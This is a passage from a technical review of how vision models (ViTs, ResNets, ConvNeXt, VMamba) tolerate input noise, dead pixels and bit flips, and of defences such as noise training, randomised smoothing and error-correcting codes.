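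Accuracy at the expected σ, together with accuracy on clean pictures, is more useful for choosing a classifier. Kim and colleagues recommend the 21K-trained ViT-B with 32-pixel patches as an example of a robust design, but it classified 65.31% of noisy pictures correctly, compared with 73.50% for the version with 8-pixel patches. The larger patches do have a practical advantage, because the network processes only 49 patches instead of 784.

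The evidence that lower input resolution helps is stronger. In all 12 pairs of networks that differ only in resolution, the one with the smaller input (224 or 256 pixels wide, against 384) had the better rank difference. In nine of those pairs it was also more accurate under noise. The gap was under half a point in four of the nine, but 6 points for an older ViT-B and almost 10 points, the largest, for ViT-Tiny.

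### Larger filters and smaller pictures

Kim and colleagues explain the effect of patch size with a theorem about how much noise a filter lets through. For independent noise, the variance of a filter's output is the noise variance times the sum of the squared weights, which they call the noise gain. A filter that averages k × k pixels has k² weights of 1/k² each, so

noise gain = k² × (1/k²)² = 1/k²

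For a 16 × 16 filter the gain is 1/256, and for a 32 × 32 filter it is 1/1,024. Noise with σ = 0.2 leaves the smaller filter with a standard deviation of 0.0125 and the larger one with 0.00625. The theorem extends the 1/k² limit to any filter that keeps slow changes in brightness and suppresses fine detail more strongly as it gets larger. Its exact condition is that the response to a wave of frequency r is at most

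(1 + βkr)^(−1−δ)

for some positive constants β and δ. Simulations with plain averaging filters and bell-shaped ones agreed with the theorem.

The filters in a real network need not meet this condition. A 16 × 16 patch in three colours contains 768 values, and the first layer of ViT-B turns them into 768 numbers, so it can keep the fine detail and the noise along with it. The theorem also doesn't account for the loss of useful detail. Accuracy falls as patches get larger, which suggests that losing detail hurts accuracy more than reducing noise helps it. The small benefit of Yin and colleagues' low-frequency filter also suggests this.

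According to a second theorem, shrinking a picture by a factor s, after smoothing it to avoid artefacts, cuts the noise variance of each remaining pixel to about 1/s² of its original value. Going from 384 to 224 pixels is a factor of 1.71, which leaves about 34% of the variance, so σ = 0.2 becomes about 0.12. This works if the noise is in the picture before shrinking, as sensor noise would be. If a tester adds noise of a fixed σ after shrinking the picture, that noise is not reduced.

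To test these ideas under controlled conditions, Kim and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on five smaller data sets (pets, general objects, aircraft, birds and cars), varying the first-layer filter size and the image resolution. They added noise with σ between 0.1 and 0.22 only during testing. Larger filters and lower resolutions raised accuracy on noisy images. These experiments are better evidence than the ViT pairs that larger first-layer filters help, although the data sets were small.

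### Average and max pooling

If each of the k activations in a pooling window carries independent noise with variance σ², the noise in their average has variance σ²/k. Taking the maximum also introduces an upward bias, because the value that noise raises most tends to be the largest.

If four activations in a pooling window are all 0.5 on the clean image and noise with σ = 0.2 is added to them, average pooling gives a mean output of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Max pooling gives a mean output of about 0.71. Its mean squared error is about six times that of average pooling for this window, and about 23 times for a window of nine activations.

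The comparison changes if one activation stands out. Suppose the clean values are 1, 0, 0 and 0, as they might be where a filter detects an edge. Average pooling gives 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.1, only 2.5 standard deviations from the output of an empty window. Max pooling gives about 1, compared with about 0.2 for an empty window, and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 or less. The edge is easier to detect after max pooling, even though the output has a larger error. The theorem covers only how far the pooled value moves from its clean value, so it doesn't show which method classifies better.

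In experiments by Kim and colleagues, average pooling tolerated noise better than max pooling. They replaced the max pooling in the ResNet stem with average pooling and measured accuracy on noisy test images, averaged over five training runs.

| Data set | ResNet-50, max | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-101-D, max | ResNet-101-D, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 41.8% | 49.3% | 51.0% | 56.3% |
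| General objects | 57.2% | 60.8% | 62.1% | 63.7% |
| Aircraft | 27.3% | 43.1% | 39.1% | 49.5% |
| Birds | 26.1% | 26.8% | 29.0% | 32.2% |
| Cars | 42.2% | 51.2% | 56.0% | 56.4% |

Accuracy varied by 1 to 4 points between runs, so the gains for ResNet-50 on birds and ResNet-101-D on cars are too small to distinguish from this variation. Changing the pooling in ResNet-101-D raised or lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points.

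Other details of the stem matter too. Kim and colleagues compared four published ResNet variants, C, D, S and T. D and T, which use average pooling to shrink the activations between stages, did best on noisy images. C and S both skip values instead of averaging them, but on noisy aircraft images C reached 26.1% accuracy and S only 5.5%. The main difference between C and S is that S has a wider stem, so pooling can't explain that gap.

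### Normalisation constants

Many supervised ViTs subtract 0.5 from each pixel value and divide by 0.5. CLIP networks divide by about 0.269, 0.261 and 0.276 for red, green and blue. Noise with σ = 0.1 therefore has a standard deviation of 0.2 at the input of these ViTs and about 0.38 in the green input channel of a CLIP network.

Kim and colleagues use this to bound the network's sensitivity. If a change of length d in the normalised picture can move the network's output by at most L × d, then a change of length d in the original pixels can move it by at most L × d / c, where c is the smallest normalisation constant. With the same L, the bound for the CLIP constants is 0.5 / 0.261 ≈ 1.91 times the bound for a constant of 0.5.

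This describes the worst case, and L need not stay the same. A network with first-layer weights 1.91 times smaller and a suitable offset would exactly cancel the change of constant. The constants can matter in practice because fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a new task, changes the pretrained weights only a little.

Six CLIP networks were fine-tuned on pet pictures, once with the CLIP normalization constants and once with 0.5. With 0.5, accuracy on noisy pet pictures rose in all six, by 6.5 to 21.6 points, and it also rose on the other four data sets. Two supervised ViTs gained a point or less on the pet pictures, although the bound changes by the same factor for them. With 0.5, the CLIP networks reached 75.6% to 87.2% on noisy pet pictures, still below the 89.2% and 92.6% of the two supervised networks. The constants therefore explain part of the difference on this task,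 and something in the weights must explain the rest.

Replacing single blocks of layers in a CLIP network with those of a supervised network raised accuracy on noisy images by about 2 points at most. This is weak evidence about the weights, because many of the swaps also reduced accuracy on clean images. CLIP networks also have an extra normalisation layer just after the stem. Kim and colleagues trained ViTs with and without this layer, and those with it did better under noise, so it isn't the cause of CLIP's weakness under noise.

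On ImageNet itself, CLIP networks are not clearly worse under noise. Four CLIP versions of ViT-B averaged 69.2% accuracy on noisy images, compared with 67.2% for four supervised versions. The CLIP versions had worse rank differences because their clean accuracy was higher.

Kim and colleagues note that they tested only additive Gaussian noise, not attacks, weather or sensor-specific artefacts, and that their results, which come from one library and a few data sets, may not carry over to medical images or video. They add that the 1/k² rule also holds approximately for photon noise in smooth parts of an image.

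### Convolutional networks, transformers and state-space models

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative robustness had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. Newer networks made fewer mistakes on corrupted images mainly because they were more accurate on all images. Relative robustness to noise has since improved. ResNet-50 lost about 31 percentage points of accuracy on average at σ from 0.08 to 0.38 in tests by Yin and colleagues, while ViT-Large lost 9 points in harsher tests by Kim and colleagues.

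*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) compared several families of architectures on 5,000 ImageNet images with the ImageNet-C corruptions. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, and Swin is a transformer that limits attention to small windows. State-space models such as VMamba process image patches in sequence along set paths and maintain a running summary. Their computation grows linearly with the number of patches, while that of full attention grows quadratically. MambaVision combines state-space layers with attention.

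The table gives their scores for Gaussian noise, on a scale where ResNet-50 scores 100 and lower is better.

| Family | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 131 | 67 | 30 |
| Swin | 73 | 60 | 54 |
| ConvNeXt | 52 | 51 | 56 |
| VMamba | 57 | 38 | 53 |
| MambaVision | 115 | 110 | 97 |

How the architecture families rank depends on network size. Among the tiny networks, the convolutional ConvNeXt did best and ViT did worst. Among the base networks, ViT did best by a wide margin. Malik and colleagues think this may be because it was pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset.

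The scores are safer for ranking the models than for judging how far apart they are. ViT-Tiny scored 426 on pictures with reduced contrast. If that were a plain ratio of error rates, ResNet-50 could have been wrong on at most 23% of those pictures, which is about its usual error rate on clean ones.

Training can change results under noise as much as architecture does. Kim and colleagues tested several ViT-B networks with the same patch size and resolution, and accuracy on noisy images ranged from 57.13% to 74.50% depending only on the training method and data. Some training methods include noise or similar changes to the images. A comparison of two architecture families is therefore convincing only if both were trained the same way.

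A model that does well on average across corruption types can still do poorly on noise. MambaVision-S had the best mean corruption error of the small networks (50.5) but scored 110 on Gaussian noise, worse than ResNet-50. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) reports that the tiny and small versions of VMamba beat comparable transformers by almost 6 points on ImageNet-C, but that the base versions were only about 1 point better or were worse. Those figures pool all corruption types, so they don't show how VMamba handles noise.

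*CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen et al., 2025) also ranked VMamba above transformers and convolutional networks. The benchmark uses an image generator to turn pictures into paintings, sketches or toys, or to add snow, fog and sandstorms, so its ranking doesn't directly apply to sensor noise. It does give another example of the effect of training. On its error measure, where lower is better, a ViT-B network trained with an older recipe scored 0.926 and one trained with a newer recipe scored 0.610. ConvNeXt fell between them at 0.686.

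The form of attention seems to matter little for noise. Standard attention uses the softmax function to make the weights in each patch's average add up to 1. In *Your Attention Matters*, Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared it with four alternatives in small ViTs. One of them, doubly stochastic attention, also makes the weights that each patch receives across all the averages add up to 1.

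Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues ranked five kinds of attention by their robustness to fog, although the paper's subtitle mentions noise. They switched to fog because the five performed about equally in early trials with Gaussian noise. Networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and tested on foggy ones kept 76.4% of their clean accuracy with doubly stochastic attention, 76.3% with a simplified linear form and 75.6% with softmax. Such small differences are weak evidence even for fog. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 classes, softmax kept more accuracy than doubly stochastic attention in the same test.

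### Bit flips and the design of the network

In its summary of earlier work, *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (2026) describes research on faults in neural networks as the study of flipped bits in weights or activations, and doesn't mention input faults. Most conclusions about how well architectures tolerate damaged images therefore rest on arithmetic or on tests of similar damage.

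The input's number format probably matters more than the network's architecture, because a single bit flip can turn a floating-point input into an enormous value or NaN. Convolutional networks and transformers that read 8-bit integers directly largely avoid these errors.

At the same bit error rate, a larger network receives more flips in its weights, but the number of flips in an input picture depends on the picture's resolution. A 384×384 picture has 2.9 times as many bits as a 224×224 picture and so receives 2.9 times as many flips, although the share of damaged values stays the same.

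The two variance results from Kim and colleagues also apply to independent flips in 8-bit pixels, because they depend on the variance of the errors, not on a Gaussian distribution. Averaging four independent errors divides their variance by four, whether they come from noise or flips. A flip of the most significant bit, worth 128 levels, would shift the output of a 16 × 16 averaging filter by only half a level. Kim and colleagues also expect max pooling to amplify black and white specks, which resemble flips of the top bit. Median pooling, which takes the middle value of the window, would remove the specks in a flat area as long as they make up less than half of the values.

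The choice of activation function changes the effect of only some faults. Sigmoid limits huge values, while ReLU lets huge positive ones through, as in the road-scene networks of Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues, but neither can repair a NaN. ViTs usually use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that also lets large positive values through.

Normalisation layers can confine an error or spread it. *CREATE* (2026) studied robot systems in which a planner network chooses the steps of a task and a controller network carries them out. Bit flips in the outputs of layers with 8-bit inputs strongly skewed the planner's normalised values but disturbed the controller's less.

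In a ViT, layer normalisation could limit the harm from a huge input value, because it rescales each patch separately and usually does so before attention mixes the patches. A damaged patch would then enter the attention layer with values of ordinary size and pass only a limited error to the other patches. If the prediction comes from a separate class token, a list of numbers that collects information from all the patches, one enormous pixel might do no more harm than one wrong patch out of 196. In ResNet-50, the same pixel would dominate the final average. This reasoning is based on the design, and it fails for NaN, because a single NaN patch makes every weighted average that includes it NaN.

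### Faults in the arithmetic of vision transformers

*Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared four transformers with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, all using 8-bit integers. In most tests, the researchers flipped bits in the results of multiplications and additions, so the faults were in the activations rather than the input images. They measured accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet images at error rates from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁷.

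ResNet-18 began to lose accuracy at an error rate of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while two of the transformers, Swin-T and CaiT-XXS-24, did not until about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. The transformers also declined more gradually, whereas both ResNets collapsed quickly once they began to fail. The test applies the same error rate to every operation, so a network with more operations receives more flips. This makes the transformers' result more impressive where they do more arithmetic. Still, the advantage is only a factor of three in the error rate, and it comes from a handful of networks.

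Xue and colleagues then protected one part of each network at a time and measured how much accuracy returned. The feed-forward module, which processes each patch separately between the attention steps, was the most fragile part of the transformers. Attention was much less fragile, which they attribute to softmax keeping the attention weights between 0 and 1 however large the error. GELU and softmax were a small but noticeable weak point. In the ResNets, the convolutions accounted for most of the vulnerability.

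One of the experiments concerned the input. Pictures were divided into blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, the error rate was set so that accuracy fell by 10%, and a single block was protected to measure how much accuracy returned. For the ResNets, blocks near the centre mattered most, since objects in ImageNet pictures tend to be in the middle. For the transformers, the important blocks were scattered fairly evenly. A memory fault might therefore hurt a ResNet more at the centre of a picture than at the edge, with less difference for a transformer.

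Xue and colleagues suggest in their introduction that soft errors in the input affect transformers less because attention uses the whole image. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it fixed the loss at 10% in advance. It shows where damage matters in each network but can't show which network loses more.

### Dead pixels and missing blocks

Malik and colleagues set randomly chosen pixels to zero, which resembles bit flips in the input more closely than Gaussian noise does. Each network in the table below classified at least 96.7% of the test pictures correctly when they were undamaged. Setting 10% of the pixels to zero damages about as many pixels as a bit error rate of 0.5%, but the damage is harsher because a dead pixel loses all three colours and a bit flip usually changes only one. The table also gives the scores for Gaussian and impulse noise.

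| Network | Gaussian noise score | Impulse noise score | Accuracy with 10% dead pixels | Accuracy with 50% dead pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 30 | 28 | 85.6% | 43.3% |
| VMamba-B | 53 | 40 | 89.7% | 42.1% |
| Swin-B | 54 | 49 | 85.1% | 31.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 56 | 46 | 89.7% | 47.3% |
| MambaVision-B | 97 | 76 | 90.1% | 27.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 100 | 54.4% | 11.9% |

No architecture family is the most robust to both noise and dead pixels. ViT-B has the best noise scores but is less accurate than three other networks at 10% dead pixels. MambaVision-B is nearly as bad as ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise, yet it is the most accurate network at 10% dead pixels, then falls behind again at 50%. The clearest result in the table is that all five modern networks are at least 30 points more accurate than ResNet-50 at 10% dead pixels. Whether they would keep that lead with real bit flips is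 unknown, since none of these studies compared the accuracy loss from input bit flips across several families.

A damaged compressed file can lose whole blocks of the picture, which changes how patch size matters. When Malik and colleagues removed a random half of a picture's 16 × 16 pixel blocks, ViT-B was still right 89.2% of the time and Swin-B 93.3%. When they removed half of the picture in 8 × 8 blocks, the block size of JPEG, ViT-B fell to 40.0% and Swin-B to 88.4%. ViT-B reads 16 × 16 patches, and only about one in 16 of those would survive intact in the second case, compared with half of Swin-B's 4 × 4 patches. That may explain part of the gap, although ConvNeXt-B, whose first layer also reads 4 × 4 patches, fell to 58.1%. ResNet-50 was right on 2.4% of the pictures with the larger blocks missing and 0.6% with the smaller ones.

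## What training and input checks add

Training a network on noisy images recovers much of the accuracy lost to noise, and checking the stored data stops the most destructive bit flips. Neither method can replace the other, because noise training helps little against a pixel value of 10³⁸ and checks on stored numbers cannot remove sensor noise.

### Training on noisy pictures

Noise training adds fresh Gaussian noise to training pictures, clips the results to the valid range and keeps the correct labels. The engineer chooses σ and the share of pictures that receive noise.

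Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, further trained a ResNet-50 already trained on clean ImageNet images, adding noise to half of each batch. The clean half helps preserve accuracy on clean images, because a network trained only on noisy ones would have little reason to use fine detail. Training noise with σ of about 0.5 gave the best average accuracy on ImageNet-C, although the strongest Gaussian noise in that benchmark has σ = 0.38.

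The table gives accuracies for ResNet-50. The last column follows from the two before it, since three of the 15 corruption types are noise.

| Training | Clean pictures | All 15 types | 12 types without noise | 3 noise types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% | about 27% |
| Patch Gaussian | 76.0% | 43.6% | 43.7% | about 43% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% | about 40% |
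| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% | about 59% |
| Gaussian, five σ values from ImageNet-C | 76.1% | 49.2% | 45.2% | about 65% |
| Adversarial noise | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% | about 65% |

Training with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 more than doubled accuracy on the benchmark's noise types and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.2 points. Training at the benchmark's own five noise levels, which are the ones used in the test, raised accuracy on noise further but improved it less on blur, weather and digital damage.

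In adversarial noise training (last row), a small second network learns which distribution of independent pixel noise causes the most classification errors, and the classifier trains on that noise. Rusak and colleagues also increased random Gaussian noise on each picture until the network mislabeled it. The median amount corresponds to σ of about 0.10 for the ordinary network, 0.19 after Gaussian training and 0.35 after adversarial noise training. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses a change designed for each picture, does not provide the same benefit. One ResNet-50 trained this way reached 29.1% on ImageNet-C, 10 points below the network without it.

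Patch Gaussian, introduced in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019), adds noise only inside a square at a random position. On CIFAR-10, noise over the whole of every picture lowered clean accuracy from 96.2% to 94.1%, while noise in patches raised it to 96.6% and also gave a lower corruption error. The benefit was smaller on ImageNet, where ResNet-50 lost 0.4 points of clean accuracy and its mCE fell from 75.3% to 71.4%, compared with 73.9% for noise over the whole picture. Judging by the table, leaving half of the pictures clean works at least as well as leaving part of each picture clean.

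The averages can hide losses on particular corruptions. According to *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), earlier studies found that training with Gaussian noise made networks worse on fog and low contrast. This is plausible because a network that relies less on fine detail has to rely more on broad differences in brightness, which fog and low contrast weaken.

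### Newer tests of noise training

Adding noise to a small share of the training pictures may be enough to make a network more robust to that noise. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with noise on 0% to 100% of the pictures, ten times for each setting. Most of the gain came by 10%. When black and white specks covered 20% of pixels, accuracy was about 25% for a network trained only on clean pictures and about 91% for one trained with 10 to 20% noisy pictures. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed between 91% and 92%. Gaussian noise gave the same pattern, except that at σ = 0.5 accuracy on clean pictures fell as the share of noisy training pictures rose. Each network was tested on the type and strength of noise it was trained on, so the result doesn't show that 10% is enough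 for unexpected noise.

Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) instead used clean and noisy pictures in separate passes through the training set, with one all-noisy pass after every five clean ones. Their paper is *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data). They compared this schedule with newer methods, including AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of a picture into one.

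| Network | Training | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 25.8% | 89.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Impulse noise | 25.1% | 87.3% |
| ResNet-50 | AugMix | 23.8% | 83.2% |
| ResNet-50 | AugMix and impulse noise | 23.3% | 82.0% |
| ViT-B | Ordinary | 20.1% | 69.5% |
| ViT-B | Gaussian noise | 19.5% | 66.1% |
| ViT-B | AugMix | 17.8% | 62.4% |
| ViT-B | AugMix and Gaussian noise | 17.5% | 60.8% |

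AugMix helped more than training with noise did, and combining the two helped slightly more than AugMix alone. The gains are small. The mCE values are comparable only with each other, because 89.1% is far above the 76.7% that other studies report for an ordinary ResNet-50. Impulse noise worked better for ResNet-50, while Gaussian noise worked better for the transformer.

Wiemann and colleagues also derived what the noise does to training. The loss is the number that training tries to reduce, and for weak Gaussian noise its average is approximately

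loss with noise ≈ clean loss + (σ²/2) × (sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the input values)

A second derivative measures how sharply the loss curves as one pixel value changes, so noise training favours networks whose loss changes gently around each picture. Impulse noise adds another term because, on average, it pulls each value towards mid-grey. Random bit flips in 8-bit pixels also pull values towards mid-grey on average, so impulse noise is a plausible stand-in for them in training, though this study didn't test bit flips.

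The trade-off between clean and noisy accuracy remains. Wiemann and colleagues shrink the weight updates from noisy passes so that they don't overwhelm those from clean passes. When they removed this limit on CIFAR-100, mCE fell from 47.5% to 43.1%, but clean error rose from 24.9% to 27.6%, above the 25.7% of ordinary training.

### Re-estimating the layer statistics

Noise shifts and widens the activations, while batch normalisation goes on using the mean and variance that it stored during training. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, replaced the stored values with new ones from the corrupted pictures. This needs no labels and no further training. With n corrupted pictures, the new mean and variance are

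mean = (N × stored mean + n × new mean) / (N + n)

variance = (N × stored variance + n × new variance) / (N + n)

The number N sets how much weight the stored values keep. If noise raises the variance of an activation from 0.25 to 1, the formula with N = 16 and n = 8 gives a variance of 0.5. The next layer then receives values with 1.4 times the usual standard deviation. Without the correction, it would be twice the usual.

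For an ordinary ResNet-50, mCE fell from 76.7% to 71.4% with one test picture, 65.0% with eight and 62.2% with all 50,000 test pictures of the same corruption and severity. Average accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 50.7%, slightly more than Rusak and colleagues gained with Gaussian noise training. Combining the two methods also worked well, lowering the mCE of a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial noise from 63.4% to 53.6%.

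The gain disappeared in networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, where mCE changed from 51.7% to 51.6% in one case and rose from 45.7% to 47.3% in another. The method also needs batch normalisation, which standard vision transformers don't have. It suits a camera whose noise stays the same for many frames, or a low-voltage buffer with a steady flip rate. A soft error in a single picture leaves no time to gather new statistics, and if all the frames show the same scene, the new statistics may reflect the scene as well as the noise.

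### Randomised smoothing

Noise can also provide a mathematical guarantee. Randomised smoothing, in the form studied by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, adds fresh Gaussian noise to many copies of a picture, classifies every copy and returns the most common label. If the underlying network gives that label with probability p_A, and p_A is above one half, no change to the picture shorter than

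R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter the smoothed answer. Φ⁻¹ reverses the function Φ from the linear classifier, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 because Φ(1.28) = 0.9. With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, R is 0.32.

The proof imagines the worst network that still has the measured p_A. Changing the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The most harmful network turns out to have a flat boundary at right angles to that movement, and it still gives the original label with probability

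Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Cohen and colleagues also proved that p_A alone can't support a larger radius.

A program has to estimate p_A from a limited number of copies. If 10,000 copies all get the same label, p_A is at least 0.9993 with 99.9% confidence, so at σ = 0.25 the radius can't exceed 0.80 with that many copies. A larger σ allows a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to classify. The table shows the results on ImageNet. Its last column gives the number of most-significant-bit flips, each in a different pixel value, that fit within the radius.

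| Radius | σ | Correct on clean pictures | Correct with a guarantee | Top-bit flips covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 3 |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% | 15 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 35 |

The guarantee depends on the Euclidean length of the change. Changing each of 10,000 pixel values by one brightness level gives a length of 0.39, while flipping the most significant bit of a single value gives 0.502. With σ = 0.25, covering that single flip requires p_A above 97.8%, which more than half of the ImageNet pictures do not reach. Random flips at p = 0.1% have a combined length of about 7 in a 224 × 224 picture, far larger than any radius in the table. No useful radius is large enough to cover a flip in the top exponent bit of a floating-point input.

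Random flips rarely do as much harm as the worst change of the same length, so the label may survive them even without a guarantee. Other kinds of smoothing noise could work better against a few large errors. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes extensions of smoothing to regions of other shapes and negative results on what it can achieve.

### Training on bit flips

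Fault-aware training flips bits while the network learns. It worked well against flips in CIFAR-10 images in tests by Stutz and colleagues. Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, spread the flips over the 8-bit inputs, weights and outputs of every layer. With a 1% loss of accuracy allowed, a small digit classifier tolerated over 50% more flips than it did with ordinary training, and a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 tolerated three times as many. Accuracy without faults was the same.

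The test favours the method in two ways. Vinck and colleagues trained the networks with the same number of flips that they later used in testing. They also left out flips in the 32-bit biases and running sums because these were so large that they made training unstable, and assumed that the hardware protects those values. The input image is only a small part of the data they corrupted, so the results provide little evidence about flips in inputs alone.

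Yayla and Kumar (2026), in *MCEL*, argue that fault-aware training is slow, because the program must randomly decide whether to flip each bit, and that it reduces accuracy when the flip rate used in training is high. Their alternative flips no bits. During training, it subtracts a fixed amount from the correct class's score, so the network needs a wider gap between that score and the others to get the same loss. With 4-bit weights, this raised accuracy on pictures of clothing by 15.3 points when 1% of the weight bits flipped. The benefit was smaller with 8-bit weights. A wider gap should also help against damaged pixels, unless the network's sensitivity to them grows in proportion, but Yayla and Kumar tested only flips in the weights.

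### Error-correcting codes

With an error-correcting code, the memory controller calculates check bits when it writes data and again when it reads the data back. If one bit has flipped, the pattern of mismatches between the two sets of check bits identifies it. Graphics processors usually have 16 check bits for every 256 data bits, according to Ko and colleagues. Of the 65,536 possible patterns, 272 each identify a single flipped bit. Most of the others indicate errors that the code can detect but not correct.

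An 8-bit picture of 224 × 224 pixels fills 4,704 such blocks. At a bit error rate of 0.01%, the picture contains about 120 flips, and on average fewer than two blocks have more than one flip. The code repairs all the other damaged blocks, and a video system could skip a frame with unrepairable damage. At a rate of 1%, about 76% of the blocks have two or more flips, so the code is almost useless.

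Extra bits reduce the error more when they protect only the most significant bits. Suppose a program stores the top two bits of each pixel value three times and takes a majority vote. Each of these bits is then wrong only if at least two of its copies flip, which has a probability of 3p² − 2p³, or 0.03% at p = 1%. The typical error of a pixel value falls from 14.8 levels to 4.4, which is what an unprotected picture would have at a flip rate of about 0.09%. The picture needs 50% more memory, which would use up part of the energy that low-voltage memory saves.

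In floating-point data, the sign and exponent bits are the obvious ones to protect, but protecting only the top exponent bit is not enough at high error rates. Ko and colleagues flipped one bit position at a time in the weights and activations of a language model, Llama-3.2-1B. Flips in the other exponent bits also did severe damage at rates around 10⁻⁸. Sign and fraction flips did little harm below 10⁻⁵.

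### Range checks

A range check tests whether a value lies within its possible range. After normalisation with the usual ImageNet constants, a red value must lie between −2.12 and 2.25. If a bit flip turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸, clamping it to 2.25 leaves an error of 1.75, while replacing it with 0, the average red value, leaves an error of 0.5. The program has to test for NaN separately, because a NaN never tests as greater or less than a limit.

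The range check misses flips in 8-bit pixels because the damaged value is still a valid pixel value. For example, a change from 100 to 228 moves the normalised input from −0.41 to 1.79, well within the limits. The check can also miss floating-point flips, such as a flip of the top exponent bit that turns 2.0 into 0. A stricter check could accept only the 256 values a normalised colour channel can take, as long as the program hasn't resized the picture after converting it to floating point. This would catch most floating-point flips, but not the change from 100 to 228.

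Programs can also clamp activations to the range seen on clean data, which would limit the effect of an enormous input value after the first layer. Like an input check, this misses a damaged value that falls within the normal range.

RangeGuard, the method of Ko and colleagues, gets around this by storing information about the original value. It divides all possible numbers into a few ranges and gives each range a short code. When the memory controller writes a block of data, it calculates check bits from the range codes, not the data bits. When it reads the block, it recalculates the codes and uses the check bits to find any value that has moved to another range. It then replaces that value with a typical one from the original range. Flips that leave a value in its range stay uncorrected, so they don't use up the check bits' limited capacity for correction.

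The method uses the same 16 check bits per 256 data bits as ordinary error correction, and one version can repair up to 64 damaged bits in a block. Ko and colleagues tested it with faults in weights and activations stored as bfloat16, not in input images. The faults mixed single-bit flips with bursts of up to 32 bits, and they ran 100 trials at each error rate.

| Network | Accuracy drops sharply without protection | Accuracy stays near normal with RangeGuard |
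|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | around 10⁻⁸ | up to 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3.1-8B | around 10⁻¹⁰ | up to 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3.2-1B | around 10⁻¹⁰ | up to 10⁻⁶ |

In a simulated graphics processor, the extra checking slowed programs by 0.008% on average. The gain was much larger for the language models than for the image classifier. These rates are also low for input data. At a rate of 10⁻⁷, only about one in five 224 × 224 pictures would contain a flipped bit, even in bfloat16.

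RangeGuard can also handle 8-bit values, using two-bit range codes. If the four ranges in a picture were 0–63, 64–127, 128–191 and 192–255, a change from 100 to 228 would move the pixel from the second range to the fourth. The controller would detect this and could replace 228 with 96, reducing the error from 128 levels to 4. This version can repair only one group of four neighbouring values in each block of 32, so at p = 1% many blocks would still contain more damage than it could correct.
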